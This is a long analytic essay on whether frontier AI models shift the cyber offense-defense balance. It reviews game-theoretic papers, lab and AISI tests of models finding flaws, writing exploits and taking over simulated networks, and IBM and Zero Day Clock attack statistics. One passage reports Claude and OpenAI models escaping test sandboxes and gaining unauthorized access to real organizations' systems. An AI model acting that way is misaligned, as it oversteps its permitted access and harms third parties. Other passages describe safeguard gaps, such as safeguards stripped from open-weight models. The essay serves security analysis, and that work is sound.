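The model never adds to its 100 flaws, but programmers write new ones every day. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows why this matters. The paper is about attacks on AI systems themselves, but its reasoning carries over to ordinary software. The defender will eventually close every flaw if the set of flaws is finite, each open flaw has some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing, and repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing, the defender can still close each flaw eventually, but there may always be another one open. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten an attacker's stay without making break-ins rarer.

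The model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) centers on the steady arrival of flaws. The defender has to discover each flaw, which then waits in a queue for repair. Meanwhile, each attacker who uses the flaw attracts others. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attackers multiply at a rate below both the defender's discovery rate and the repair team's spare capacity, which is its repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

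In the paper's numerical example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, below both the discovery rate of 0.25 and the spare repair capacity of 0.20, and a flaw is exploited an average of 34 times before it is patched. AI then doubles the abilities of both sides. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, the average number of exploits becomes infinite, driven by a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers.

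The example shows that equal improvements to attack and defense can still change the balance between them. The result is less alarming than it looks, because AI in the example doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish with a flaw and move on. Doubling that rate too would reduce the attackers' growth to 0.30, and the defender would stay ahead. Cosandal and colleagues also try a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and there the average stays finite. The more lasting lesson concerns the slowest step in defense, since a company that patches very well but discovers flaws late gains little from patching even faster.

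The simple model also assumes that both sides have the same tools. Unequal access to AI can matter more than how good the AI is. With perfect repair and q = 0.5, a defender with p = 0.9 leaves the attacker only 5 usable flaws, while one with p = 0.1 leaves 45. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models unequal access as a race in which an AI company decides who gets a new model first. The attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

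In each one-week round of the race, each step has some chance of success. The researchers based those chances on estimates from five "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles, which were given test results for real models. The estimates imply that if both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to have an exploit ready, and a defender needs about ten to ship the patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks and the defender usually ships the patch first.

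When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the losses fell by more than a quarter. The researchers preferred to give the defender a head start of 24 weeks. Their precise figures deserve little trust, since a language model estimated the inputs and the race involves at most three flaws. They also assumed that AI does not help users install patches faster, which accounts for some of the pessimism in their results. But their reasoning supports programs like Project Glasswing and goes against the view of IBM's Rob Thomas, who wanted such models in the open.

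The simple model also leaves out attacks that don't use a software flaw. A thief can log in with a stolen password, and a bookkeeper who believes a convincing email may send the money without any break-in. Patching doesn't prevent either, so if AI makes deception easier, attackers can gain even while software gets safer. The model also stops at the moment of entry, and what happens afterward can help the defender. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find something valuable and get away with it, and a company that notices within ten minutes may lose very little.

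### A software maker and a hospital

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objected to sweeping claims about cyberspace before current AI models existed. Slayton defines the balance for a particular pair of opponents, comparing the value of an attack minus its cost to the attacker with the value of defense minus its cost to the defender. The result depends on the organizations' skills as well as their technology. A tool does little for attackers or defenders who can't fit it into their work.

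The main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, which used four zero-days in Windows. Slayton calculated that Stuxnet, though often cited as proof of what attackers can do, probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little. Slayton also argues that attackers have less of an advantage when the target is physical machinery. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, adds that attack and defense require similar skills, and that much of attackers' apparent advantage comes from their simpler goals and from poor management by defenders.

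If Slayton is right, the same AI model can make one organization safer and another less safe. For example, a large software maker might fix 95% of the flaws it finds, while a small hospital installs repairs for 30%. If AI raises everybody's chance of finding a flaw from 0.5 to 0.9, then in the simple model the number of flaws attackers can use falls from about 26 to 13 for the software maker and rises from 43 to 66 for the hospital. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but the difference in direction is realistic enough. The software maker owns the code and can test a change overnight, whereas the hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then find an hour when it can restart a system that the wards are using. Some of the hospital's equipment may be so old that nobody makes patches for it.

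When the software maker fixes a flaw, the hospital can be in more danger for a while, because attackers learn about the flaw from the published patch and the hospital is among the last to install it.

Murphy and Stone call organizations like this hospital "trailing-edge" and think the scaling argument hardly applies to them, because it assumes that defenders invest more as the threat grows. Many of these organizations have invested little because they reasonably guessed that nobody would bother to attack them, and they tend to spend more only after a serious breach. As attacks get cheaper, that guess becomes wrong before these organizations increase their spending.

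Access to the best models was also uneven, at least at first. The think tank IAPS reported in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) that the makers of the equipment that controls power grids and water plants appeared to be missing from Project Glasswing. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the program's participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. IAPS also estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, a gap just long enough for the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend. A hospital benefits only if its suppliers are in the program and it installs their patches before the head start ends.

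Lohn points out that defenders choose how much risk to accept, and can disconnect a system they are unable to protect. The hospital can do this regardless of what AI it or its attackers have. For example, it can take a scanner offline right away if the scanner doesn't need the internet, although staff will then have to transfer the images by hand.

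## What controlled tests show AI models can do

IBM called frontier models a "step change in offensive capability". Since April 2026, several groups have tested that claim by giving a model a target and counting how often the model succeeds.

The controlled tests give strong evidence about AI models' ability to find a flaw, build an exploit, and link flaws into an attack path, but very little about their ability to complete an intrusion while the target's staff and software try to stop it. Headlines about the tests often don't distinguish between these four abilities.

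### Finding a flaw

Anthropic ran the tests that set off the debate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on April 7, the day the company announced the model, describes a month of work with it. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and let the model read the code, run the program and experiment. In a one-paragraph prompt, they essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each starting from a different file so they would not all find the same flaw. In almost every case, nobody helped after the first prompt.

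The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but the larger figure is the fairer price because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A similar search of FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services use, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit.

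Anthropic said it had found thousands more serious flaws. Its team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard checking tool can tell a real memory error from an imagined one. Another copy of the model then reviewed each report, and security contractors checked the most serious ones by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's figure of "thousands" is based on the assumption that the remaining reports are just as good. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws at that point, so outsiders could inspect very little. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings it had not released, so that it can later prove it had them.

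Because the tests focus on memory errors, the results are also less relevant to a company like the furniture wholesaler. A portal can show a page to the wrong person without crashing or misusing memory, so a model has to understand what the portal is supposed to do to notice the mistake.

Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than its predecessors, but not by as much as the publicity suggested. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs, and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, caused 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Opus 4.6 had also found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them real. This fits the remark by IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, that experts could find the same flaws with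 older models.

The difference was much larger at the top of the scale, where Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any.

### Building an exploit

A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but an attacker usually needs to make the program do more than crash. In another of Anthropic's April tests, models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 other attempts.

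*Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report about the model, puts Mythos Preview's rate of full or partial success at 84%, which implies about 250 attempts. But two of the flaws were much easier to exploit than the rest. When Anthropic removed them, the model still made some progress in 85% of attempts, but its rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Most of the 181 exploits must therefore have relied on those two flaws. Opus 4.6 had no full successes without them, so Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead, though by a smaller margin.

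Researchers at several universities have since produced broader tests, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two of them in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. It leaves V8's main internal protection switched on and scores each exploit automatically. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's makers checked the records. Mythos Preview successfully exploited one of the flaws using a method that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's makers, had once discussed with another expert and that they had dismissed as too complicated.

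ExploitGym, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, covers far more software but turns the protections off. Even so, Mythos Preview completed fewer than 20% of the tasks within the two-hour limit.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on June 8 that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. The report was based on *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), a study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. An N-day is a flaw that has a public patch which some users haven't installed. Working backward from the patch to the flaw used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or longer to exploit.

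Xiao and colleagues gave the models 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models could see the changed source code for Firefox, but for Windows they had only compiled programs, some standard analysis of them and Microsoft's short public notices. The models worked alone, with a command line and a text editor. The table shows Mythos Preview's results in all five exploit tests.

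| Test (2026) | Flaws | Attempts | Exploits by Mythos Preview | Exploits by other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, April | Flaws found by Opus 4.6 | About 250 in total | 181, mostly on two flaws | Opus 4.6: 2 |
| ExploitBench, May | 41 in V8 | 6 per flaw | 21 | None |
| ExploitGym, May | 898 in V8, Linux and other open-source software | Two-hour limit | 157 | Opus 4.6: 15 |
| Firefox patches, June | 18 | 3 per flaw at each stage | 8 | Opus 4.8: 2 |
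| Windows patches, June | 21 | 3 per flaw | 8 | None |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Mark Hughes's figure of nine hours is in the same range. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

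For these times, Xiao and colleagues took the fastest of three attempts at each stage and left out about two hours of preparatory analysis for the Windows files. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine running outside the browser, so an attacker would still have to get through the browser's other defenses. The Windows exploits gave full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not involve choosing a victim, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection.

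The claim that a lone operator could now do this "with no specialized expertise" has weaker support. Specialists chose the flaws, built the test environment and prepared the files. The best evidence for the claim is an anecdote from April about people who had no security training but were engineers at an AI company, Anthropic. They asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

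None of this makes the usual patching schedule safe, though. Microsoft's automatic service for business customers typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of a company's enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. If an exploit takes a day to develop, unpatched machines are exposed for most of that period, which used to be a reasonable safety margin.

### Getting through a whole network

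The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for short puzzles and for a simulated company network. In the puzzles, a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

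The simulated network, called The Last Ones, is a better test of linking flaws. It has around 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and a goal, and gets no human help. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

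AISI did not give a price for Mythos Preview's attempts, but said that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Even at ten times that price, ten attempts would cost $8,500. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which ends in an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computers it had to get through first, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a later version of the model took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

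AISI also measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because both models had solved nearly all of its test tasks.

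Mythos Preview can fairly be called a "step change" in building exploits, while the evidence on finding flaws and crossing networks fits very fast but more continuous progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison on AISI's expert puzzles, in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The technology site The Decoder notes that this gap is within the margin of error. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that both models scored near the maximum on many of the older tests, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits.

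A second outside test comes from Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cyber services, mainly to the US government. Its Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far a model gets in taking over a company network. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), each model controlled an attacking computer and typed its own commands, with no extra tools or human guidance. Booz Allen tested each model both with and without a stolen employee login to start from, and repeated each test. It used network records, not the model's own account, to determine how far the model got. Booz Allen did not publish the number of attempts or the cost.

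In the first edition of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), in September, only Claude Mythos 5 could take over the network reliably, although three other models did so occasionally. In the revised ranking of October 28, which covers 30 models, three could do so reliably. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, having gained full administrative control in every attempt, with and without the stolen login.

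Results in the first edition also suggest that artificial tests can overstate what models can do. Nearly all the models did well at finding a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. But only Anthropic's most advanced models found a real, previously unknown flaw in a large program, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. One leading model analyzed the right component correctly but then concluded that it was safe.

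### Newer models, and who can use them

The April scores are already out of date. FireCompass, a security vendor citing Anthropic's figures, gives ExploitBench scores of 34% for GPT-5.5, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos 5. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the tests it published. The model at the top of Booz Allen's list is therefore probably not the strongest that exists. Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it better still at discovering vulnerabilities.

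OpenAI's models have improved just as quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that Irregular, a security research company, ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The main test used current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new zero-days in a widely used database system and a mobile device. Its average success rate in sustained, multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are for the September model and are only a rough guide to what its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, can do.

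Most customers can't use all of this ability. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organizations that apply for access and pass a check. FireCompass reports that the earlier Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tests with its safeguards on. The laboratory results above come from restricted models or from public ones with the safeguards switched off, so they show what a model can do rather than what a criminal with a subscription can get it to do.

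However, safeguards don't cover everything. Booz Allen found that models which refused to carry out an attack still helped look for flaws in compiled software. In September, OpenAI's general model refused one stealthy attack task, but another of its models, tuned for security work, accepted it. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, so it's hard to write a rule that blocks only attackers.

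Open-weight models are a bigger gap in the safeguards, because anyone can download them, run them on private computers and remove their safeguards. The developer can't monitor the users or withdraw the model. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. A full-length run through The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

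If that gap held, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, since GLM-5.2 had matched only the models from before the jump. Booz Allen's October results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the ability. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model in seventh place, scored 70 for taking over a network, compared with 86 for the best American model. The highest score for a Chinese model in September had been 47. The American models were still clearly ahead at finding flaws.

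IBM's claim has become more accurate over time. Opus 4.6, which was generally available in April, almost never built a working exploit on its own. By October, attackers could download a model that got most of the way through Booz Allen's test network, and use it without any company monitoring them.

### When somebody is defending the network

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated networks had no staff monitoring them and no defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

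Monitoring matters more as an attack gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that somebody acts on. An attacker who could otherwise complete every step would be caught 81% of the time. If the chance were 1% per step, because the company monitors poorly or the attacker moves carefully, the figure would fall to 28%. A success rate from an unmonitored network therefore doesn't carry over to a monitored one.

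Getting caught can also make the next attempt less likely to succeed. In a laboratory, each attempt starts from the same clean network. At a real company, the security team may respond to a failed attempt by closing the flaw, changing the passwords and looking for the attacker. A 30% success rate is so useful to an attacker because retrying is easy, but it stays easy only if nobody notices the failures.

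The limited evidence on whether AI models can avoid detection is mildly encouraging. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at attacking simulated networks and at exploiting flaws, but 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor. The whole set had only 22 tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it's striking that evasion barely improved when nearly everything else did.

Tests against strong defenses have had mixed results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to get that rating. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, working with OpenAI on the same model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest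 group. One of the model's best results was an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off a protection that ordinary users have. The two accounts are compatible if "well-protected" includes many systems that are not fully hardened, as it probably does.

Booz Allen reports the largest effect of defense, saying that its defenders cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% by using deception to mislead them. It doesn't give the number of trials or say what the attackers were trying to do, and it launched a product for this kind of defense, Vellox Labs Guile, on the day it published the report (Booz Allen, 2026). The idea is plausible, since a model that acts on whatever it reads can act on false information, but the 95% figure needs an independent test.

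Real networks are also less tidy than test networks. Test designers make sure that a route to the goal exists, and a model with that information can keep looking until it finds one. The wholesaler's network may have no route, or it may have one through an old stock-control program that is not in any model's training data. In one of the few trials on a system built for actual use, AISI staff used frontier models for two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform, and found and fixed several problems. This shows that the models can be useful on an unfamiliar system, though here they had the cooperation of its owners.

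### Why the tests may understate the danger

Most of the omissions described so far would help the defender, but the tests also leave out things that would help the attacker, starting with the software around the model. Booz Allen tested its models with almost no added software, but an attacker can add a harness, a program that gives a model tools, keeps track of what it has learned and helps it recover from mistakes. When Booz Allen gave a harness to Claude Sonnet 5, ranked 15th of 18 in September, it performed about as well as the leader, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* draws the natural conclusion that the ranking matters less than it seems to. Booz Allen has not published similar tests of the Chinese models, so their scores could greatly understate what a competent attacker would achieve with them.

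Models also do better when they can use more tokens. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures task length, so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says this understates what they can do. On The Last Ones the limit is 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The Decoder reports that in AISI's charts, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens. A patient attacker with a valuable target could use more tokens than either limit allows.

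Most of the tests also forbid a person from helping the model during the attack. A model that gets stuck at step 22 has failed, but a criminal watching it could suggest a different approach and let it continue. The average number of steps completed may therefore be a better guide to what an experienced attacker could do than the number of complete takeovers. It is less useful for judging what beginners could do, because they wouldn't know what to suggest.

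Scores also go out of date quickly, even for one model. Mythos Preview achieved three takeovers in ten attempts, and a later version with the same name achieved six. AISI is now building networks with active defenses, because undefended networks have become too easy a test to distinguish the best models from one another.

Disclosures in July 2026 also showed that the tests did not always keep models contained. After OpenAI said that models had broken out during testing and entered another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

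## What records of real attacks show

In a laboratory, testers choose the target and leave out the defenders. Real attackers don't have these advantages, so IBM's warning also needs to be checked against investigators' records of actual break-ins. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) presents the company's own records for 2025, the last full year before the warning.

IBM reported that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 40% of incidents. It also reported a 44% rise in attacks that began with a public-facing application, meaning software anyone on the internet can reach, such as the furniture wholesaler's order portal. In May 2026 IBM repeated the 44% figure in an article about AI and the speed of attacks, and said AI had helped the attackers find and use the flaws.

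### What the 44% measures

X-Force's best evidence comes from its incident responders, who investigate break-ins at customers and so learn how real attackers got in. Its penetration testers learn only which weaknesses IBM's own staff could use. Its analysts also follow the dark web, where, as IBM points out, attackers often exaggerate their successes. In a blog post, IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), Limor Kessem of X-Force connects the 44% to the incident responders' work. Even so, they see only organizations that noticed an intrusion and called IBM.

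IBM's press release and report highlights don't say whether the 44% is a rise in the number of these attacks or in their share of all attacks. The arithmetic suggests that it is a rise in number. In 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers stick with effective intrusion points, valid credentials and exploits* (2025), public-facing applications were the way in for 30% of X-Force's incident response cases. Going from 30% to 40% is a rise of a third, and rounding can't stretch that to 44%. But if the number of such attacks rose by 44% while their share went from 30% to 40%, the total number of incidents rose by 8%:

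1.44 × 30 ÷ 40 = 1.08

That is plausible for one year of work at an incident response business. The calculation assumes that X-Force worked out the shares the same way in both years.

The number of incidents can rise because IBM has more customers or a busier year, so the one-third rise in share better measures how attackers changed. It is still a large shift for one year. The share of incidents in which attackers got in with stolen or otherwise valid logins rose only slightly, from 30% to the 32% reported in Security Boulevard's *IBM X-Force Report Surfaces Increased Exploitation of Public-Facing Apps*. If the categories don't overlap, all other methods of entry fell from 40% of incidents to 28%.

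### IBM's explanations for the rise

In its February press release, IBM said the 44% rise was "largely driven by missing authentication controls and AI-enabled vulnerability discovery". The highlights page of the same index, IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), instead attributes the rise to an increase in supply-chain attacks and doesn't mention AI as a cause. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker compromises a supplier or a developer's tools to reach the companies that depend on them.

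Kessem's blog post adds a third account, in which the number of flaws keeps growing and misconfigured and complicated software makes matters worse. The claim about AI also varies in strength. Computer Weekly's *Application exploitation back in vogue, says IBM cyber unit* reports that the X-Force team thinks AI tools "may be driving" the trend.

All of these could be partly true. An attacker might use AI to find a flaw in a supplier's software and then use that flaw against fifty of the supplier's customers. But IBM didn't say how much of the rise each cause accounts for, and only supply-chain attacks have a published trend. IBM says the large ones nearly quadrupled in five years.

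Missing authentication is a weaker explanation than it seems. IBM found that attackers could exploit 56% of the nearly 40,000 flaws it tracked in 2025 without logging in. IBM gave no figure for 2024, and the share can't explain a rise if it was about the same that year. The 56% is also a share of disclosed flaws, most of which attackers never use.

The release and the highlights contain no measurements of AI use. IBM did not report how many incidents involved attackers using AI to find the flaw, or describe how an investigator would know. The 44% figure is therefore good evidence that attackers went after exposed software more often in 2025, but almost no evidence that AI was the reason.

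IBM's account of ransomware differs in the same way between the two pages. X-Force counted 109 active extortion groups in 2025, up from 73. The press release attributes the growth to leaked tools, established playbooks and AI. The highlights mention the tools and playbooks, and add that criminals move between group names, but leave out AI. The number of publicly named victims rose by only about 12%, so the average group had about a quarter fewer victims than the year before. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI let less skilled people into the business, but it could also result from a few large gangs splitting up.

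The index's executive summary is more careful than the press release. In it, IBM says AI "has not changed playbooks" but has made attacks much faster and more efficient. IBM also says weak logins, badly configured access and poor patching gave attackers openings "far easier to exploit than advanced or novel techniques". In 2025, at least, many of IBM's customers had problems that an attacker could exploit without a frontier model.

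### From 23 days to nine hours

In May, Mark Hughes claimed that frontier models had cut the average time to exploit a published vulnerability from 23 days to nine hours. That would be stronger evidence if it held up.

Both figures match those on the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig and several collaborators launched in March 2026. The project's wiki entry, *Zero Day Clock*, lists an average of 23.2 days for 2025 and nine hours for 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's briefing for security chiefs, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026), also took a figure of about nine hours from the Clock. The briefing was last updated on May 1, less than three weeks before IBM's May announcements. IBM hasn't confirmed that Hughes used the Clock, but both numbers are unlikely to match by accident.

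If Hughes took the nine-hour figure from the Clock, both it and the 23-day figure are averages from real attacks, so he was comparing like with like. But the 2026 average was far from ready to use. The nine-hour figure also looks like a laboratory result, and Anthropic's tests did produce exploits about that fast.

Zero Day Clock's calculation, described in its *Methodology*, includes only the roughly 1.5% of flaws with CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers, that attackers have demonstrably used. For each flaw, it takes the time between the flaw's appearance in the US government's vulnerability database and the earliest exploitation date in a few catalogs of known attacks. It groups the flaws by the year in their CVE number, removes the shortest 5% and longest 5% of times, and averages the rest.

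| Year in the CVE number | Flaws that attackers used | Average time to exploit | Share under attack by the day of publication | Number under attack by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 830 days | 19% | about 52 |
| 2020 | 359 | 487 days | 23% | about 83 |
| 2022 | 450 | 263 days | 34% | about 153 |
| 2024 | 620 | 53 days | 48% | about 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 21 days | 54% | about 261 |
| 2026, to May 11 | 44 | 2.4 days | 68% | about 30 |

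The figures come from the project's audit of May 11, 2026, except for the last column, which multiplies the second by the fourth.

The recent averages are too low because slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose that five flaws become public on the same day and that attackers eventually use all of them: the first 20 days before publication, the second on the day itself, and the others 10, 100 and 700 days afterward. The average is 158 days. Two months after publication, however, only the first three attacks have happened, and their average is minus three days. Attackers had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018 but at most four months to exploit those from 2026, which makes the whole curve look steeper than it is.

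The figure for 2026 also varied widely. It was 1.6 days in March, about nine hours in the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, and 2.4 days in the May audit, about a week before Hughes's article. Because the average covers only 44 flaws, one more attack that took 20 days could raise it by nearly half a day, which is more than the entire nine-hour figure.

Since then the average has gone below zero, which means that attackers typically started before the flaw was public. Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware reported an average of minus eight hours on July 23 in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (2026). A month later it was minus 23 hours, according to *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026). Gerlach, who writes for a company that sells software testing, acknowledges that an unfinished year biases the average downward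 but argues that the bias can't push it below zero. The example with five flaws shows that it can. A negative average does require some attacks before publication, but the Clock has plenty of those for every year since 2018.

The dates are also doubtful. Jericho (2026), who works on the competing database VulnDB, points out in a critique titled *Zero Day Clock* that the CVE system doesn't record when a flaw first became public. If a software maker publishes a patch on March 1, attackers use the flaw on March 5 and the official entry appears on March 10, the Clock records an attack five days before disclosure, even though customers had had four days to install the patch. The Clock's makers acknowledge that late entries can have this effect. For 2024, Jericho found 320 zero-days on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. Jericho has an interest in defending VulnDB, but the difference is large enough to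 need some explanation.

(Some of the errors go the other way. One of the Clock's catalogs, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the day on which the agency listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack.)

Hughes spoke of the time to exploit *published* vulnerabilities, but attackers were already using about two-thirds of the 2026 flaws by the day of publication, so those attackers can't have needed nine hours to work from the published notice. The Clock also has no column for AI, so its data can't show that attackers were using frontier models, which was the point of the comparison.

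The records still show a real but less dramatic trend. The number of flaws under attack by the day of publication rose from about 52 for 2018 to about 298 for 2024, and attacks that come long after publication have little effect on this count. Some of the rise reflects better record keeping, since CISA's catalog began only in late 2021. Most of it also came before AI models could reliably write exploits, so AI can't have started the trend, though it may well be adding to it now. The number fell slightly for 2025.

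The security company Rapid7, which tracked serious flaws separately, found that the average time to exploit fell from 61 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). The number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used rose from 71 to 146. The Clock's average fell from 53 days to 21 over the same period. The two datasets probably overlap, since Rapid7 also uses CISA's catalog, but together they are good evidence that exploitation became about twice as fast in 2025. That is already bad news for a company that patches once a month, but it is a much smaller change than a fall from 23 days to nine hours, which would make exploitation about sixty times as fast.

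An average isn't very useful to the wholesaler, because the danger comes from the fastest attacks. Gerlach quotes results from Google's threat intelligence team on flaws that attackers began to use only after disclosure. Attackers exploited 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A wholesaler that takes five days to install a patch would have been too late for between 12% and 29% of them.

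Faster exploitation hasn't led to a matching increase in damage so far. The Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, as quoted in the wiki entry, says that many of the most serious recent incidents involved stolen logins, deception or compromised suppliers rather than zero-days. It calls the Clock "a leading indicator" of what attackers will be able to do, "not a direct measure of current damage". That reading is sensible, and IBM could have presented the nine-hour figure the same way.

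### Cases in which AI did the work

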